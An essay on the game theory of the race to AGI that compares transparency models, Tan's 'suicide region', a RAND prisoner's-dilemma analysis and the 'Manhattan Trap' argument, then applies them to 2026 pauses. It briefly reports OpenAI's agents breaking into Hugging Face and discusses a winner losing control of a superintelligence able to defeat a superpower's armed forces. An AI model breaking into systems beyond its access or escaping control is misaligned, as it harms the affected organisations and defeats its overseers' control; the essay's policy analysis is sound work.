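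Teams relax when they learn they are far apart, as the Americans might have done, but take more risks when they learn they are close. In very decisive races the second effect is larger, so publishing every team's capabilities makes the race more dangerous than if each team knew only its own. When luck plays a larger part, publishing them makes the race safer.

People who disagree about whether AI is winner-take-all will also disagree about transparency. If a lead of a few weeks decides the outcome, a public ranking of the best models gives leading developers reason to panic whenever they slip. Otherwise, the same ranking can reassure them that they can recover from a bad month.

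Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the race was still going on. If every contestant can cause harm before the race ends, each has even less reason to be careful, because it bears the whole burden of its precautions while everyone shares the benefit.

### If second place is worth nothing

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that danger alone won't stop the race, however large it is, because a global catastrophe would harm the loser as much as the winner.

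Suppose that AGI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first, that deploying it costs 10, and that there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs each side 1,000. Tan assumes that the country that comes second gets almost nothing even if all goes well. The expected results are:

- Deploying first: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −130
- Coming second: 0 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −200

Both countries lose, but the first to deploy loses less. The catastrophe takes 200 from each, so it doesn't affect the advantage of being first, and neither would a loss of a million each. Tan calls the range of prizes for which countries deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", which here runs from 12.5 to 262.5. A worse catastrophe widens the region because the prize has to be bigger before deployment is worth the risk, while the incentive to be first stays the same.

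If the country that comes second gets 45 percent of the prize, then, leaving the catastrophe aside, the first country gets 44 − 10 = 34 and the second gets 36, so neither wants to go first. By Tan's formula, the second country's share would have to be about 49 percent, a large concession from the winner, for the countries to wait as long as is best for both together. Tan's other remedy is to make developers deposit money that they forfeit if they deploy AGI without an independent safety certificate. Ideally the deposit would be twice each country's loss from the catastrophe, but Tan admits that nobody could pay that much.

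The result depends on assuming that the rival will deploy, as well as that second place is worthless. Tan compares going first with letting the other country go first at the same level of risk. But if neither country deploys, both get zero, which is much better than −130. A country that was confident its rival would wait would therefore wait too. Tan's defence is that the race has already begun, so each side assumes the other will press on. That may be true, but then the trap consists partly of each side's expectations about the other, which can change.

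### If second place is worth something

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), considers two countries before either has committed itself. Each chooses whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by neglecting precautions. If either accelerates, both bear the added risk.

Suppose first place is worth 100, the added risk costs each country 15, and a country that holds back while the other accelerates still has a 30 percent chance of coming first. The table shows what one country can expect:

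| Second place is worth | This country | If the other holds back | If the other accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | holds back | 50 | 15 |
| 0 | accelerates | 55 | 35 |
| 50 | holds back | 75 | 50 |
| 50 | accelerates | 70 | 60 |

If second place is worth nothing, each country does better by accelerating, no matter what the other does. Both end up with a payoff of 35 when they could have had 50 by holding back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty without penalties wouldn't help, because each country would gain by breaking it.

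If second place is worth 50, each country does best by copying the other, which game theorists call a coordination game. Both can be content to hold back if each trusts the other to do the same, so the useful policies are those that build trust, such as inspections.

A country gains by accelerating when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. Here *x* is the chance that a country that holds back alone still wins, *A* and *B* are the values of first and second place, and *c* is the expected loss from the added risk. In the example, first place is worth 100, accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and the expected loss is 15. The higher chance of winning is worth 20 if second place is worth nothing, so the country gains by accelerating, but it is worth only 10 if second place is worth 50, so the country does better to hold back.

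A loss of 25 would also turn the race into a coordination game, even if second place were worth nothing. Abraham and colleagues think fear of a catastrophe can produce restraint, because in the RAND report a country's rival may hold back if it does, and then neither bears the added risk. Tan thinks fear can't produce restraint, because in Tan's model the rival deploys anyway.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the stakes in the same way. If they don't, one government's mistake can be enough to start a race. Suppose second place is really worth 50, but one country thinks it is worth nothing. That country accelerates no matter what it expects the other to do. The other country knows the real value of second place, but its best response is to accelerate too, since that gives it 60 instead of 50.

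The paper also models a race with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. If second place is worth nothing, a country gains 5 by accelerating alone. When AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, a country that must pick one pace and stick to it will still hold back if doing so earns it at least 0.56 more per round than accelerating alone. When the chance is 50 percent, holding back must earn it at least 5 more per round, so restraint gets harder as AGI gets closer.

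In practice, I expect accelerating to earn more in the meantime, because faster developers have better products to sell. Threats can partly offset this incentive. If each country threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does, both may hold back, as long as they would profit less if both raced than if both held back. But this works only if each can tell when the other is cheating.

### Whether racing defeats itself

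A country that accepts that the race is winner-take-all might conclude that it had better win. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that this conclusion undermines itself. They grant the racers' assumptions that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this, then examine what else those assumptions imply.

Rivals would have strong reasons to stop the leader. A country about to lose its nuclear deterrent might risk a limited attack on the leader's data centres or chip factories, or steal the leader's models. Good security makes theft harder, but that leaves attack as the rival's main option. Concentrating a project at one secure site also gives an attacker a single target.

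Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the leader might avoid this and doubt all of them. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing, and the leader wouldn't need to race either. The leader might keep its progress secret, but that is hard when a project uses so much power and so many chips. Or the rivals might think they could still win, but then the race would be very close, and the leader wouldn't have the extra time for safety that people often cite as a reason to get ahead.

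Next, the winner might lose control of its AI, which would be especially dangerous because the AI could defeat a superpower's armed forces. The very fast progress that would produce a decisive lead also makes losing control more likely. Finally, the few people in charge of such an AI could use it against their own country, so an American victory could end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

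Katzke and Futerman think each country would rather hold back if the other did. They call this a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the coordination game in the RAND report.

Those racing reply that if they hold back, somebody worse will win. Katzke and Futerman use an example to show why this is persuasive. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it goes ahead, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it stops. If it considers being at China's mercy as bad as losing control, it will go ahead, because that seems less risky.

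The self-defeat argument implies that 10 percent is too low an estimate of the risk of racing. With the danger of war and of a takeover at home included, the risk might be 35 percent. Holding back is then better unless the United States thinks China is more than 35 percent likely to go ahead. If the United States is sure that China will, even a 35 percent risk looks acceptable. The argument is therefore strong against starting a race and weaker against continuing one.

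Tan expresses part of the racers' reply as a "saviour premium", the extra reason to go first that comes from thinking oneself more careful than one's rival. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000, and a country thinks its own AI is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's 70 percent, the premium is 100, equal to the whole prize in the earlier example. Both sides may think they are the more careful one, and then both go faster, though at most one of them is right. The premium also grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people most worried about AI may have the strongest reason to race. Tan counts Amodei, Musk and Altman among those who have justified their work this way.

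Governments can try to estimate and reduce the second number in the example, the chance that the rival goes ahead. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States could create the rival it fears by racing against China.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about checking that a country is keeping its word, because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy. I doubt this. Claude Mythos Preview had unusual hacking ability, but it was a general-purpose model from a company that sells chatbots. The data centres that serve customers can also train the next model, so an inspector would have to look at what the chips were doing, not just count them.

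### The pauses of 2026

Some AI companies slowed down for a while in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its training after its models hacked into Hugging Face, and Anthropic also paused some of its training. In September Amodei called for AI development to slow down, and the United States and China agreed to a dialogue about AI.

The pauses count against the simplest version of Tan's argument. Tan expects that "warning shots" (accidents short of a global catastrophe) won't slow the race unless they change what the players stand to gain or lose. OpenAI paused after an accident, but the accident did change what it stood to lose. Lawsuits, angry customers and new regulation would hurt OpenAI and not its rivals, so these losses don't cancel out as the losses from a shared catastrophe do. Tan's argument is also about the final decision to deploy AGI, and a company that thinks this decision is still some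 way off has time to be careful now.

A company's willingness to pause briefly is only weak evidence of how much it thinks it would gain by winning. Suppose it believes that the winner will get 100 and everyone else nothing, and that a few weeks' pause would lower its chance of winning from 50 to 49 percent. The pause would reduce its expected gain by 1, which it would accept to avoid an accident with an expected loss of 2. A two-year pause might lower its chance to 10 percent and its expected gain by 40, so it might well refuse to stop for that long. If a company pauses, we can infer that it expected the benefit to exceed the loss, but not whether that was because the prize was small, the danger was large or the pause was too short to matter.

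Amodei could make his call whether or not he sees the race as a prisoner's dilemma, because players in that game also want everyone to hold back. In the RAND table, both countries prefer 50 to 35 even when second place is worth nothing. A company near the front also has a selfish reason to want a joint slowdown, since it would keep its place. If a company speeds up once it is sure that its rivals have stopped, it is in a prisoner's dilemma. Companies can't yet check what their rivals are training, so nobody has seen how one would behave with that assurance.

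In September, President Trump said that a smart president is all it takes to rein AI in, according to the headline of a *New York Times* article that Rendall and colleagues cite. They also quote him as proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" This is good evidence that belief in winner-take-all AI has reached the top of the American government, but it doesn't show that the belief is true. Similar statements from companies are less reliable evidence of what they believe, because a company that wants fewer rules has a reason to talk about a race whether or not it believes in one. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, wrote in August about the importance of accelerating American innovation and slowing geopolitical rivals.

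Talks between the United States and China don't show which game they are in either, because governments talk in both coordination games and prisoner's dilemmas. Talking might be nearly enough in a coordination game, if each side came away believing that the other would hold back, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would achieve nothing without inspections and penalties. A government that doesn't know which game it is in would do well to ask for inspections, since they help in both, and they are most useful early on. Tan warns that once a country learns that its rival is about to deploy AGI, it may rush out an unsafe system, unless it has some assurance that coming second won't mean losing everything.
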